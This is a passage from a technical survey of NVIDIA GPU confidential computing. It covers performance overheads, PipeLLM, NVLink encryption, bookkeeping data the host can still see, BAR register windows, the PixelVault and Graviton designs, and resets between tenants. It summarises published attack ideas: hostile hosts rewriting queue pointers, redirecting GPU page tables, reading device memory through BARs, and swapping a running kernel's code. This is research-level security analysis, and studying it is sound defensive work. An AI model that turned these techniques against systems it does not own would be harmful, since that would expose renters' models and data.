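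This estimate is rough, but it fits the measurements the post quotes from *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025). With four GPUs in confidential mode, a training step took 8 times as long on average.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested inference with two models on a rented H100 in Google's cloud. It reports throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1%, as a share of the lower, confidential throughput. As a share of normal throughput, the losses are 15% and 17%.

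| Work | Hardware | What crosses an encrypted path | Cost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, tuned software | 8 B200s | Prompts and tokens, plus traffic between GPUs | About 3% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
| Serving models of 7 and 30 billion parameters | 1 H100 | Prompts and tokens | 15% and 17% less throughput | Wang, Waqas and Smith |
| Serving an 8-billion-parameter model, unmodified software | 1 B200 | Prompts and tokens, with the GPU waiting for each copy | 34 to 39% less throughput | Asad and Grunseid |
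| Serving models too big for the GPU's memory | 1 H100 | Weights, again and again | 83 to 88% less throughput | Tan and colleagues |
| Training, with encryption circuits on the link between GPUs | 8 B200s | Intermediate values and other traffic between GPUs | Steps 11 to 13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit numbers | Asad and Grunseid |
| Data-parallel training | 4 GPUs | Gradients | Steps 8 times as long on average, 41.6 at most | Lee and colleagues |

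Asad and Grunseid traced the 34 to 39% loss on a single B200 to waiting. Very little data crosses the link in that setup, so bytes per calculation can't explain the loss. Normally, the serving software copies each batch of new tokens back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode, the copy function doesn't return until the copy is complete, so the GPU sits idle. When they moved the copying to a separate thread, most of the loss disappeared in tests with a larger model, leaving a median loss of 1.2% across ten combinations of prompt and answer length.

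Each kernel launch also incurs a fixed delay. On a B200, each submission took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. The serving program vLLM made about 185 submissions per step, which added 2.28 milliseconds to a 4.51-millisecond step. A CUDA graph reduces this delay by recording a long series of launches and submitting them together. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step in one graph cut the slowdown from 2.41x to 1.04x.

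Software of this kind may also explain part of the loss on the H100, but Wang, Waqas and Smith didn't profile their system, so they can't say what caused it. They found that averages can mislead capacity planners. In confidential mode, the larger model's throughput stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests, when it was completing 0.84 requests a second. In normal mode, throughput kept rising up to 40 simultaneous requests, where it reached 1.01 requests a second. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% extra capacity as a starting point.

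The most favourable figures come from companies with an interest in the technology. NVIDIA advertises inference at up to 98% of normal speed, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. But Asad and Grunseid's paper reports the bad configurations as well as the good ones and explains the difference. A renter who installs standard serving software without changing it should expect a performance loss closer to a third than to 3%.

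### PipeLLM: encrypting before the GPU asks

The worst inference results come from models that don't fit in the GPU's memory. Tan and colleagues ran OPT-66B, whose weights take up 132 GB, on an H100 with 80 GB. The software keeps some layers in the VM's memory and sends them to the GPU as needed, so the CPU re-encrypts the same weights on every pass. Smaller models have a similar problem under heavy load. The GPU stores each conversation's intermediate results in a key-value cache, and when memory runs short, the software moves some of this cache off the GPU and later brings it back.

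The sender must encrypt the weights again for each transfer, because the message counter changes the IV and each ciphertext is valid for only one IV. If the GPU accepted old ciphertext, the host could replay earlier messages and recognise repeated data.

PipeLLM avoids this by encrypting data before the GPU needs it, while the GPU is still busy with earlier work. To do so, it must predict both the next piece of data and its message number. The data is fairly easy to predict because serving software usually loads layers in a fixed order and reloads caches either in the order they were moved out or in reverse. Message numbers are harder to predict because small transfers, such as prompts and new tokens, use the same counter.

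PipeLLM therefore guesses high when it predicts a message number. Suppose the counter is at 50 and PipeLLM encrypts layer 7 in advance as message 53. Two small transfers then use numbers 50 and 51. When the program requests layer 7, PipeLLM sends a one-byte dummy message as number 52, which makes the prepared ciphertext valid as number 53. If small transfers had pushed the counter past 53, PipeLLM would have to discard the ciphertext and encrypt the layer again.

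The program might also change the data after PipeLLM has encrypted it. To catch this, PipeLLM makes the original memory read-only, so any write to it causes a fault that PipeLLM can handle. It also keeps the prepared ciphertext in the VM's private memory until the program requests that data, so ciphertext from a wrong guess never reaches the host.

For models too big for the GPU, PipeLLM reduced the performance loss from up to 88.2% to under 19.6%. For OPT-30B, which fits on the GPU but runs short of cache memory under load, the loss fell from 33–53% to 5–14%. Most of the remaining loss comes from the transfer itself, which reached only about 40 GB/s in confidential mode even when encryption wasn't slowing it. In a test that forced every guess about the order to be wrong, performance dropped by only 8.3%.

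The dummy messages give the host new information about when the software is moving data in and out and how often PipeLLM's predictions are wrong. Tan and colleagues say the security implications are unclear.

### Traffic between GPUs

Large models run on several GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's high-speed connection. In the eight-GPU Hopper servers, four switches connect the GPUs. The first software for confidential mode on Hopper avoided having to protect this traffic by allowing only one GPU per confidential VM.

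NVIDIA later added Protected PCIe mode, which assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches to a single confidential VM. This mode still encrypts PCIe traffic, but NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from it to improve performance, so NVLink traffic is in plaintext. Because one VM has the whole group, no other customer has a GPU on the same switches. The remaining danger is someone with physical access to the server.

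That person could record the intermediate values that the GPUs compute from the renter's prompts, or the gradients during training. In the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a respondent agreed that a physical attack could compromise this data, but argued that an NVLink analyser may be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. This is a weak defence against a data-centre operator with time and money. Zhu and colleagues also had to work out undocumented command formats, although they could buy their analyser.

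Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has encryption circuits for NVLink, but they weren't usable at first. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a customer reported that NVLink didn't appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs, and NVIDIA promised support in a later release. A customer has since confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems work with driver version 590. NVIDIA now lists the B200 and B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption.

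| Mode | GPUs in one confidential VM | PCIe | NVLink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | 1 | Encrypted | Not available |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | 8 | Encrypted | Plaintext |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Up to 8 | Encrypted | Encrypted |

NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises protection across a whole Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, which belongs to the generation after Blackwell. A renter who distrusts the data centre's operator and needs several GPUs should therefore choose Blackwell or later.

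Asad and Grunseid measured how much NVLink encryption slows communication between four B200s. Bulk copies lost 11 to 18% of their bandwidth. The rate for an all-reduce, in which GPUs add up their partial results, fell from 185 to 156 GB/s. Small writes slowed the most, from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

How much of this a user notices depends on how the software divides the model. Tensor parallelism splits every layer across the GPUs, which must combine their results layer by layer. When the 229-billion-parameter model was split this way, the loss was about 3% across eight GPUs and 1.5% across four, and the four still delivered 94% of the throughput. Answer length also matters, because the GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt. On eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048.

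Data moving between GPUs in different servers still has to pass through the staging buffers and CPUs at both ends, because confidential mode doesn't support GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. This is a problem for services that process prompts on one group of GPUs and generate answers on another, since they have to send the key-value cache between the two. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure the slowdown. They expect direct transfers to become possible once the GPU and the network card both support TDISP, which would let the devices reach the VM's private memory without a staging buffer.

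## Command queues, pointers and timing visible to the host

A confidential VM and its GPU exchange encrypted data and a good deal of bookkeeping information through memory that the host can read and write. The bookkeeping includes message headers, pointers to the next command, and signals that a job has finished. NVIDIA's confidential mode protects some of this information and leaves the rest in plaintext. In the slides for their 2026 MLSys conference talk, Gu and colleagues conclude that the mode secures bulk data "but not always the context around it".

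They trace the gaps to NVIDIA's GPU code, much of which is older than confidential mode. Each path between the CPU and the GPU has its own message format, so NVIDIA has to secure the paths one at a time.

### Six paths on an H100

The researchers, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, used a server with two AMD EPYC 9634 processors, SEV-SNP and eight H100s. They tested two confidential VMs, each with 64 GB of memory and one GPU passed through to it. One VM used version 550.54.15 of NVIDIA's driver and the other used version 570.86.15.

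NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel-mode driver and of a second driver that manages unified memory. Gu and colleagues added code to both to record the messages the drivers exchanged with the GPU, and decoded the calls with a list of 1,588 command types from NVIDIA's development kit. CUDA is closed-source, so they substituted a modified copy of the OpenSSL encryption library to see which keys CUDA used. They also dumped the shared memory from the hypervisor to see what a hostile host would see.

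Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, had already described the same six paths in an earlier version of the study. The findings for each path are as follows:

| Path | What it carries | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the GPU System Processor (GSP) | The driver's commands and the GSP's replies | Queue pointers, message headers and a table of buffer addresses |
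| Memory transfers with the GSP | Small blocks of the driver's data | How long each transfer takes, which depends on its size |
| Fault reports | Records of failed memory accesses | A pointer that moves with each new fault |
| Unified memory | Commands that move pages and edit the GPU's page tables | Queue entries, a pointer and completion signals of the security processor, SEC2 |
| Memory erasure | Commands to wipe freed GPU memory | The text of the commands, and SEC2's completion signals |
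| CUDA | Programs, weights, prompts and results | Unknown, apart from the encrypted bulk data |

### Calls to the GPU's control processor

The kernel-mode driver manages the GPU through remote procedure calls. It sends the GSP a command with parameters, and the GSP runs the command and returns a status. The Linux kernel documentation's *drm/nouveau NVIDIA GPU Driver* page describes a command queue for the calls and a status queue for the replies.

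In confidential mode, both queues are in shared memory. Each has 63 entries and a header with a read pointer and a write pointer. The GSP locates everything using a table of 129 addresses: one for the table itself, two for the queue headers and 126 for the entries.

To make a call, the driver encrypts the command and its parameters in the VM's private memory. It adds a header with an authentication tag, a sequence number, the number of queue entries the message fills, and a checksum of the header and the ciphertext. It then copies the message into the queue. The GSP verifies the checksum and the tag, decrypts the payload and runs the command. The GSP sends replies the same way, using a different key.

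Only the payload of each message is encrypted. Gu and colleagues could read the address table, the pointers and the message headers in their memory dumps. A host can therefore watch calls arrive, count them and see which are still waiting. If a message fills more than one queue entry, its length also identifies the type of call with high accuracy.

The host can also write to this memory. Suppose the driver has put calls A, B and C in the next three entries. If the host moves the write pointer back by one, the GSP stops after B. Moving the read pointer forward makes the GSP skip A, and moving it back returns the GSP to a call it has already run. The host can't rewrite a call, because the tag would no longer match, but Gu and colleagues argue that it could change the order of calls, repeat them or leave them out.

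They present this as a possibility and report no test of it. Whether it would work depends on how the GSP uses its counters. If the encryption counter advances with every call, as it does in the copy engines, a repeated or reordered call would fail its tag check, as would every call after a skipped one. The attack would then only stop the GPU, which the host can do anyway. The checksum doesn't protect against this if it has no secret key, since anyone who changes the header can compute a new one.

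### Transfer times

The driver also needs to read and write small amounts of data in the GPU's protected memory. It does this with a call to the GSP and a staging buffer, and the GSP encrypts or decrypts the data.

Gu and colleagues timed all 4,394 such transfers over the life of one confidential VM. There were 453 reads and 3,941 writes, ranging from 8 to 4,096 bytes. The times fell into two groups. Size made little difference from 8 to 256 bytes, because most of the time was fixed overhead from the call. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer.

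A host that watches the call queue could use this difference to tell large transfers from small ones. This would leak only roughly one bit per transfer, and the leak concerns the driver's own data, since prompts and weights go through the copy engines. The researchers recorded the times with their modified driver inside the VM. A host would have to estimate them from changes in shared memory, and nobody has measured how well it could do so.

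The study recommends that every call take the same time, or that NVIDIA add random delays. This may not be enough, because a host that can read the staging buffer could probably infer the size of a transfer from how much of the buffer changed. Hiding the size would also require padding.

### Launching unified-memory work in two phases

Unified memory lets a program use one set of addresses for data in CPU memory and GPU memory. NVIDIA's UVM driver sends commands to the copy engines to move pages between the two and to write the GPU's page tables. An attacker who could forge these commands might redirect the GPU to the wrong memory.

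On an ordinary system, the CPU and the GPU can both reach the command buffers, the queue, its pointer and the semaphores. A semaphore here is a number in memory that the GPU updates when it finishes a piece of work. In confidential mode, the only memory both can reach is shared memory, which the host can change. The driver therefore has to use messages that the host could tamper with to build a queue inside the GPU's protected region, where the driver can't write.

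NVIDIA solves this in two phases. In the first phase, the driver writes set-up commands in shared memory and signs them with a key that it shares with SEC2. SEC2 checks the signature and runs the commands, which create 16 pairs of channels inside the protected region. This is enough for the largest number of tasks the driver runs at once. One channel in each pair launches work, and the other confirms the launch. The set-up commands are in plaintext, but they are fixed and contain no secrets, so a signature is enough.

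The second phase takes place each time the driver has work to submit:

1. The driver chooses a launch channel. It encrypts the task, along with a short launch program for it, and leaves both in a staging buffer.
2. A fixed routine, which the set-up commands placed in the launch channel, fetches the launch program and decrypts it into the protected region.
3. The launch program decrypts the task, writes the queue entry and pointer for it inside the protected region, and starts it on another copy engine.
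4. The confirmation channel advances the launch channel's pointer by two steps, which brings it back to the fixed routine.
5. The engines write encrypted semaphores to shared memory, and the driver decrypts them to follow the task's progress.

In this phase, the host handles only ciphertext. The queues and pointers that direct the work are inside the GPU, and the tag check fails if the host alters a task.

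SEC2's own channel lacks this protection. Its queue entries, pointer and semaphores are in shared memory, and the driver neither encrypts nor signs them. A host could change a queue entry so that SEC2 reads a different command buffer. The damage is limited because SEC2 checks the signature on the commands themselves, and the host doesn't have the key to sign its own. (A signature alone would not stop the host from presenting an old, genuine buffer again. That takes a counter inside the signed data.)

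Gu and colleagues treated this as denial of service, and therefore out of scope, in the 2025 version. In the 2026 version, they count it as a leak and a partial loss of integrity, and recommend encrypting the exposed fields. The earlier classification seems right for redirected commands, which SEC2 should reject, but the later one fits the semaphores better because a false signal could make the driver continue before SEC2 has finished.

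### Fault reports and erase commands

When a program on the GPU makes an invalid memory access, the GPU records a fault. In confidential mode, these records are in the protected region, where the driver can't read them. The GSP encrypts each one, copies it to one of two buffers in shared memory and notifies the driver through the status queue. The host can't read or alter the records, but it can see how many there are. NVIDIA reuses some registers in BAR0, the window of control registers, to tell the driver where the newest record is. The host can read those registers too.

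Gu and colleagues rate this risk as low because faults are rare, which is reasonable for a program that keeps its data on the GPU. But unified memory can also use faults to fetch missing pages, so a program that relies on it heavily could fault much more often and reveal more about its activity.

SEC2 also wipes GPU memory after a program frees it. The driver splits a large block into chunks and signs a separate command for each. SEC2 signals after every chunk, and again when it has wiped the whole block and flushed the caches. The commands are in plaintext, so the host can see when the driver frees memory and probably how much. It can't change the commands without invalidating the signature.

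The completion signals are the weaker part because SEC2 sends them unprotected, so a host could write a false one. The driver might then treat memory as clean while it still held old data. Gu and colleagues didn't show that this leads to a leak. When one GPU is passed through to one VM, the next program to use that memory would belong to the same renter, and a reset wipes the GPU between sessions. A false signal would matter most in a VM where several users share the GPU.

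### The closed CUDA path

Almost everything a renter wants to keep secret travels by the CUDA path, but the researchers could learn least about this path. They wrote a small program that allocated GPU memory, copied data and launched a GPU kernel. They saw CUDA fetch two sets of keys from the kernel-mode driver, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines. CUDA then did most of the work inside its own closed code.

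Gu and colleagues list five kinds of data that need protection on this path:

- the user's data, including model weights;
- the compiled code of the GPU kernels;
- the arguments passed to each kernel;
- the launch settings, which tell the GPU where the code is and how many threads to run;
- the command queues and their pointers and semaphores.

Tan and colleagues had already observed that user data is encrypted. Gu and colleagues expect CUDA to send kernel code in the same way. They speculate that it encrypts the arguments and launch settings, which an engine such as SEC2 then fetches, and that it either keeps the queues inside the protected region or encrypts them in shared memory. This design would be sensible and resembles the one they found for unified memory, but they couldn't confirm it, and they put question marks in place of the path's ratings for confidentiality and integrity.

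In the developer forum thread *About CE and SEC2*, someone asked how the copy engines and SEC2 work together. The reply described the names as internal and said that NVIDIA doesn't document them further. A renter therefore has to trust NVIDIA's claim that the host can't alter a kernel launch, the command that decides which code runs on the data.

### How serious the gaps are

The study found plaintext exposed to the host, but none of it contained a prompt, a weight or a key. Attacks in which the host changes the bookkeeping are all inferred from the design, with no working example.

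It is harder to judge what a host could learn by watching. The host can see when the driver makes calls, frees memory and handles faults, and can combine this with the sizes and times of the encrypted copies. Different models and serving programs probably leave different patterns. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing for AI agents, notes that researchers haven't systematically studied side channels in language-model inference inside trusted execution environments. The leaks look minor so far, but few people have tried to exploit them.

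The writable call queue is more worrying because of a driver flaw that Lin and colleagues exploited in GPUBreach. They found dozens of places where NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver used values from the GPU without checking them. One such value was the count of queue entries in a message from the GSP. An inflated count made the driver copy past the end of a fixed-size buffer and overwrite its own pointers, which is how the attack took over the host. The flaw was present in driver versions 545.23.08 to 580.95.05, which include both versions Gu and colleagues tested.

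In GPUBreach, a compromised GPU on an ordinary system supplied the false count. In confidential mode, the same count is in a plaintext header in memory that the host can write. If the driver used the count before checking the message's tag, a hostile host might be able to attack the VM's kernel, which would be far worse than learning the type of a call. Neither study tested this, and Lin and colleagues list the effect of confidential mode on their attack as unknown. They also found unchecked values in the fault records, but confidential mode should prevent the host from tampering with them because the GSP encrypts and authenticates each record.

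### Proposed fixes and NVIDIA's response

Gu and colleagues recommend encrypting the bookkeeping as well as the payloads in the call queues and SEC2's channel. With authenticated encryption, the host could no longer change a pointer unnoticed, but it could still see when something in the queue changed. SEC2's completion signals are harder to fix. The researchers couldn't find out why NVIDIA built the engine without encryption, and another engine might have to send the signals instead.

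Lin and colleagues propose that the driver copy everything that comes from the GPU into a separate buffer and check the values before using them. This would be useful in confidential mode even if NVIDIA also encrypted the headers, because it would limit the harm from any field the encryption missed.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but their paper mentions no reply. NVIDIA made one related change between driver versions. Older drivers signed erase commands with a key that the UVM driver also used, while newer ones have separate keys for erasure. One of these is an encryption key that is currently unused, and the researchers suspect that NVIDIA may eventually use it to hide the erase commands.

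NVIDIA's (2025) *Trusted Computing Solutions* release notes for driver 580 list several known security issues. One is that Protected PCIe mode can't replace its keys during a session, which gives an attacker more ciphertext to record and try to break. Queue headers, semaphores and transfer times aren't on the list. The 2024 to 2026 entries on NVIDIA's public page thanking people who reported flaws don't include any of the study's authors. NVIDIA may consider these leaks acceptable, or it may have fixed some of them without an announcement.

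The underlying cause remained in driver 590, which uses staging buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell. Gu and colleagues point out that this design makes programmers decide which data needs protection, and that they can miss some. If the GPU could read the VM's private memory directly, the queues would no longer have to be in memory the host can reach.

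## Device registers and memory exposed through BARs

On an ordinary server, a hostile host can read a GPU's registers and memory directly through the address windows that the base address registers (BARs) set up, so it doesn't have to interpret the GPU's command queues. NVIDIA's confidential mode filters access to the registers and blocks the windows onto the memory that holds the renter's plaintext.

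### What each window opens

NVIDIA doesn't document most of its registers, so much of what outsiders know comes from reverse engineering. The table below draws on *PCI BARs and other means of accessing the GPU*, from the reverse-engineering project envytools. The document mainly describes older chips, though BAR0 still covers 16 MB on an H100.

| Window | What it opens | What a hostile host could do with it |
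|---|---|---|
| BAR0 | Control registers for all the GPU's engines | Switch engines off, start queued work, change settings |
| BAR1 | Device memory, usually the part that programs use | Read or overwrite weights, prompts and results |
| BAR2 (BAR3 in some sources) | Device memory, usually the driver's control structures | Edit page tables and queue pointers |
| BAR5 | A few ports that pass reads and writes on to the other windows | Reach the same registers and memory by another route |
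| ROM window | The GPU's start-up firmware | Read the firmware |

The first 4 KB of BAR0 contain the master controls: the GPU's identity, the main interrupt settings, and switches for the engines that software can turn off.

When BAR1 is smaller than the GPU's memory, the host can still reach the rest through a movable window in BAR0. The driver needs this window before it has set up the GPU's page tables. According to *PRAMIN aperture mechanism*, a page of documentation for the Linux driver Nova, the window shows 1 MiB of device memory at a time. To move it, the driver drops the last four hexadecimal digits of the address it wants and writes the rest to a register at offset 0x1700. For example, it writes 0x12340 for address 0x0123400000. The memory at that address then appears at offset 0x700000 in BAR0. These details apply up to Ampere, the generation before Hopper.

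BAR1 and BAR3 can have their own page tables. Two registers in BAR0 set where the GPU looks for these tables, as Mirkin (2021) explains in *Understanding BAR1 Offset to imem/VRAM PA Mapping*, a reply on the mailing list of nouveau, an older open-source driver for NVIDIA GPUs. Anyone who can write to these registers can point either BAR at different page tables, and so at different memory.

Even before confidential mode, there was some device memory that the host could not access. The Linux kernel documentation describes a write-protected region that only the GPU's most privileged firmware can access. But the driver uses this region for data such as power-management settings, so it does not protect the renter's model.

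### What a hostile host could do

A host with access to these windows can read the weights at any time while the model is loaded, whereas the Hermes attack had to record them as they crossed PCIe. A short program could read all the memory of an 80 GB GPU by moving the 1 MiB window through roughly 80,000 positions. The attacker would still have to work out how the serving software arranges the weights in memory.

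The host can also mount a less obvious attack through the GPU's page tables. Volos and colleagues describe the chain of pointers that a GPU follows to reach a program's memory. A control area among the registers holds the address of each channel's descriptor. The descriptor holds the address of a page directory, which points to the page tables, and these point to the program's memory. The driver writes all of these structures through the BARs, so the host can write them too.

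The host could, for example, replace the page directory's address with that of an edited copy. The renter's GPU kernel would then read false weights or write its results to a page the host chose. The host could instead leave the renter's page tables unchanged, add the renter's pages to a channel of its own, and run a kernel that copies them out.

The host could also start and stop work. In the design that Volos and colleagues describe, the GPU fetches new commands from a queue when software changes a register called PUT. A host that can write to both the queue and this register can run any commands on the GPU. Turning off an engine only denies service, but pausing one at the right moment could give an attacker time to change memory before work resumes.

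### PixelVault: trusting behaviour the host could change

PixelVault, a research design from 2014, aimed to protect encryption keys by keeping them on an unmodified GPU. A GPU kernel ran continuously and encrypted data for the rest of the machine. It kept its master key in the GPU's processor registers, which are separate from the control registers in BAR0, and stored the other keys encrypted in GPU memory. The machine had to be trustworthy when PixelVault started, but the keys were meant to stay secret even if an attacker later controlled the whole host.

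The design had no special hardware to enforce this. It depended on how NVIDIA's GPUs seemed to behave, and Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs*, disproved three of its assumptions. (This is a different team from the one behind the Hermes attack.)

PixelVault's security depended on nobody being able to replace its code while it ran. The whole kernel fitted in the GPU's instruction cache, so the GPU should never have to fetch the code from memory again, and overwriting the copy in memory should have no effect. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a kernel that added matrices. Their program searched GPU memory for the kernel's code, which took 3.1 seconds, and changed the additions to subtractions. If the kernel's main loop was larger than 32 KB, the results changed immediately. With a smaller loop, the results changed only after the researchers wrote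 to two registers in BAR0 that flush the instruction cache, which made the GPU load the altered code while the kernel was still running.

The designers had also found in testing that a new kernel couldn't read what an earlier one had left in the processor registers. Zhu and colleagues got around this by running a second kernel alongside the first. After the first kernel ended, a modified version of NVIDIA's debugger could still read its registers while the second kernel kept running.

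The last assumption was that a debugger couldn't stop a kernel unless the programmer had compiled it for debugging. This was true of CUDA 4.2, which PixelVault used, but NVIDIA removed this restriction in CUDA 5.0. The researchers then used a debugger to stop a test program that imitated part of PixelVault and read its AES key.

All these experiments used stand-ins for PixelVault on Fermi and Kepler GPUs. They are still enough to show that the design is insecure, because any one of the three failures exposes the master key. The debugger case is the most instructive because PixelVault's designers had mistaken a missing software feature for a hardware limit.

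In the same study, Zhu and colleagues also used BAR0 registers to load altered microcode onto one of the GPU's small auxiliary processors, where it could read and write the host's memory. They concluded that GPUs were unsuitable as secure coprocessors because manufacturers keep the workings secret and can change them at any time. That was a fair judgement of unmodified GPUs, but later designs changed the GPU itself.

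### Graviton: an owner for every page

Graviton, published in 2018, removes the driver's direct access to the GPU's page tables. The driver still chooses where data goes, but it must submit each change as a request to the GPU's command processor, the unit that reads commands from the queues. The command processor records the owner of every page of protected memory and rejects any request that conflicts with that record.

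Volos and colleagues divide device memory into three regions:

- The unprotected region is open to the host through the BARs. It holds synchronisation buffers and other data that isn't sensitive.
- The protected region holds the renter's code and data, along with the page tables. The GPU's engines can use it, but the host can't.
- The hidden region is for the command processor alone. It holds the ownership record and the encryption keys.

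The ownership record stores eight bytes for every 4 KB page, including the page's owner, whether the page is free or in use, and whether the owner has to approve its release. A 6 GB GPU needs 12 MB for the record, or about 0.2% of its memory.

The renter's software runs in an SGX enclave on the CPU and obtains protected memory as follows:

1. The software creates a pair of keys, one public and one private. The driver passes the public key to the command processor and asks for a secure channel.
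2. The command processor checks that the pages for the channel's descriptor and page directory are free and in the protected region. It marks them as taken and clears the directory, so that no old entries remain.
3. It creates an encryption key for the channel, encrypts this key with the renter's public key, and sends it back in a signed report. From then on, only the renter's software can issue commands on the channel.
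4. When the software needs memory, the driver picks some pages and asks the command processor to map them. If they are free, the command processor records the new owner, locks the pages and writes the page-table entries itself.
5. It returns a summary of the new mapping, with an authentication tag made with the channel's key. The software uses this to check that all its pages are in the protected region.

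Suppose page 700 holds part of a renter's model, and a hostile driver tries to read it. If the driver asks to map the page into another renter's channel, the command processor finds that the owners' public keys differ and rejects the request. A request to release the page first also fails, because the page is locked and only the renter's software can produce the tag that approves its release. The driver can't read the page through a BAR either, because the GPU's PCIe controller checks the address range. The driver is allowed to destroy the whole channel so that it can recover memory after a crash, but the command processor wipes the pages before anyone else can use them.

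The driver also needs a way to send these requests, and it doesn't have the renter's key. Graviton gives it separate channels that can only configure other channels. The driver's channels can't use the copy or compute engines, so the driver can't use them to run work on the renter's memory.

The driver can no longer move a renter's pages to close gaps, so free memory becomes fragmented. Volos and colleagues left that problem for later work.

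### What Graviton would cost

Volos and colleagues report overheads of 17 to 33% for Graviton, but no Graviton GPU existed. Outsiders can't reprogram the command processor on NVIDIA's GPUs, so the researchers emulated Graviton's new commands on a GTX Titan Black. Each new command interrupted the CPU, which did the command processor's job over PCIe. The prototype also ran its application outside SGX.

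| Job | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Training an image classifier on the Cifar-10 dataset | 17% |
| Pricing options with the Black-Scholes formula | 26% |
| Training an autoencoder on the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits | 33% |

The 17% figure assumes a decryption circuit that the Titan Black didn't have. This job launches many short kernels, and the emulator spent 3 microseconds decrypting each launch command in software. The researchers estimated that a circuit would take about 30 nanoseconds. With software decryption, training took 53% longer, testing 57% and start-up 73%.

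Bulk copies were also slow. A 64 MB copy took 177 milliseconds, compared with 11 for an unprotected one. Graviton decrypts data with an ordinary GPU kernel, which lets programmers change the cipher without new hardware. Real hardware would avoid the emulator's interrupts and its trips across PCIe, so some of the measured overheads are too high. The figures are evidence that the idea was practical, but they can't predict the speed of a finished product.

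### NVIDIA's protected region

When one GPU is passed through to one confidential VM, all the plaintext has the same owner, so NVIDIA's confidential mode doesn't need an ownership record for each page. Instead, the hardware separates the compute protected region from the rest of the memory and blocks the host's access to that region. Older NVIDIA GPUs did something similar for film playback, keeping decoded video frames in a protected region that ordinary engines couldn't copy from. Gu and colleagues found evidence that the GPU's security processor, SEC2, sets up the compute protected region and switches the GPU into confidential mode.

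The block also applies to the renter's own driver. On an ordinary PCIe link, the GPU can't reliably distinguish reads by the confidential VM from reads by the hypervisor, so anything left open to the VM is also open to the hypervisor. NVIDIA's driver normally uses BAR2 to edit page tables and other structures in device memory. It can't do this in confidential mode, so it needs the encrypted calls and two-phase launches described in the previous section.

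The registers are harder to close off because the host needs some of them to manage the card and the driver needs some to operate it. NVIDIA uses a filter called the BAR0 decoupler, which leaves a small set of registers accessible and hides the others.

### Scanning the register space

Gu and colleagues measured how much the filter hides. They simulated a hostile host with a program that read all of an H100's BAR0 in both modes, four bytes at a time. Each scan took 4,194,304 reads.

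| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The 99.78% figure slightly overstates the filter's effect, because most of the space returned only error codes even in ordinary mode. The number of non-zero values is more informative. It fell by more than 99%, from about 333,000 in ordinary mode to 1,042 in confidential mode.

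Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of the 1,042 fields are for, though some probably report the card's health. Gu and colleagues consider the unexplained fields a security concern and want NVIDIA to say what each one does and why the host needs it.

A zero could mean that the filter hid the register, that no register exists at that address, or that the register was readable and contained zero. Some register values change as the GPU runs, such as the pointer in BAR0 that advances with each new memory fault, so a scan at another time might find more than 1,042 values.

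More importantly, the scan only read registers. The attack on PixelVault worked because the host could write to two registers that flush a cache. A register can accept writes even if it returns zero when read. NVIDIA designed the decoupler to block both unauthorised reads and unauthorised writes, but the scan didn't test whether it blocks writes. Writing to all four million addresses would be riskier than reading them, since a write to the wrong register could hang the GPU.

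The filter is inside the GPU, so the host can't bypass it by moving a BAR to another address, although moving the BAR could misdirect the VM's own accesses.

### Between one tenant and the next

When a renter leaves, the GPU's memory still holds the model. The host could then turn off confidential mode and read the memory through BAR1. Wang and Oswald note that GPUs have historically been more vulnerable than CPUs to attacks on leftover data.

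NVIDIA defends against this by tying every change of mode to a reset. The setting is stored in a small memory chip attached to the GPU, and the host can change it at any time, but the new mode takes effect only after the next reset. According to Gu and colleagues, the reset deletes all the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before that memory becomes visible on the system bus, so the host should find nothing left to read.

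Deleting the keys also protects past traffic. A host may have recorded every encrypted transfer of the session, but once the keys are gone, no one can read the recording without breaking the encryption.

Some state survives a reset by design, including the mode setting and the firmware in the card's flash memory. An attacker could tamper with the flash to affect the next renter, but the GPU checks the firmware's signature each time it starts.

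It is harder to rule out that data survives a reset in the GPU's smaller stores, such as its caches, processor registers and the working memory of its various engines. In the PixelVault study, the debugger could still read a kernel's register values after the kernel had ended. NVIDIA intends the reset to clear these stores along with the main memory. However, Gu and colleagues took their account of the reset partly from NVIDIA's patents, and their experiments on erasure traced the driver's commands, not the contents of memory afterwards. The main memory would be fairly simple to test directly, by filling it with a known pattern, resetting the GPU into ordinary mode and searching for the pattern through the BARs.

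SEC2 also wipes memory that a program frees during a session, but the weak point of this process is its unprotected completion signals. The full reset matters more when the GPU passes to a new renter, because it doesn't depend on commands from the previous renter's driver.

The host can also cut the power without warning. Memory chips keep their contents briefly after losing power, and for longer if chilled. Attackers have used this to recover data from ordinary memory modules, which they can move to another machine and read there. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is inside the GPU's package, so an attacker would have to open the package or restart the GPU, and a restart should run the same protected start-up sequence.

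### Plaintext in device memory

Everything in the compute protected region is in plaintext. Wang and Oswald list "memory encryption" among Hopper's features, but this can't refer to the GPU's own memory, because NVIDIA's compute engines work on unencrypted code and data there.

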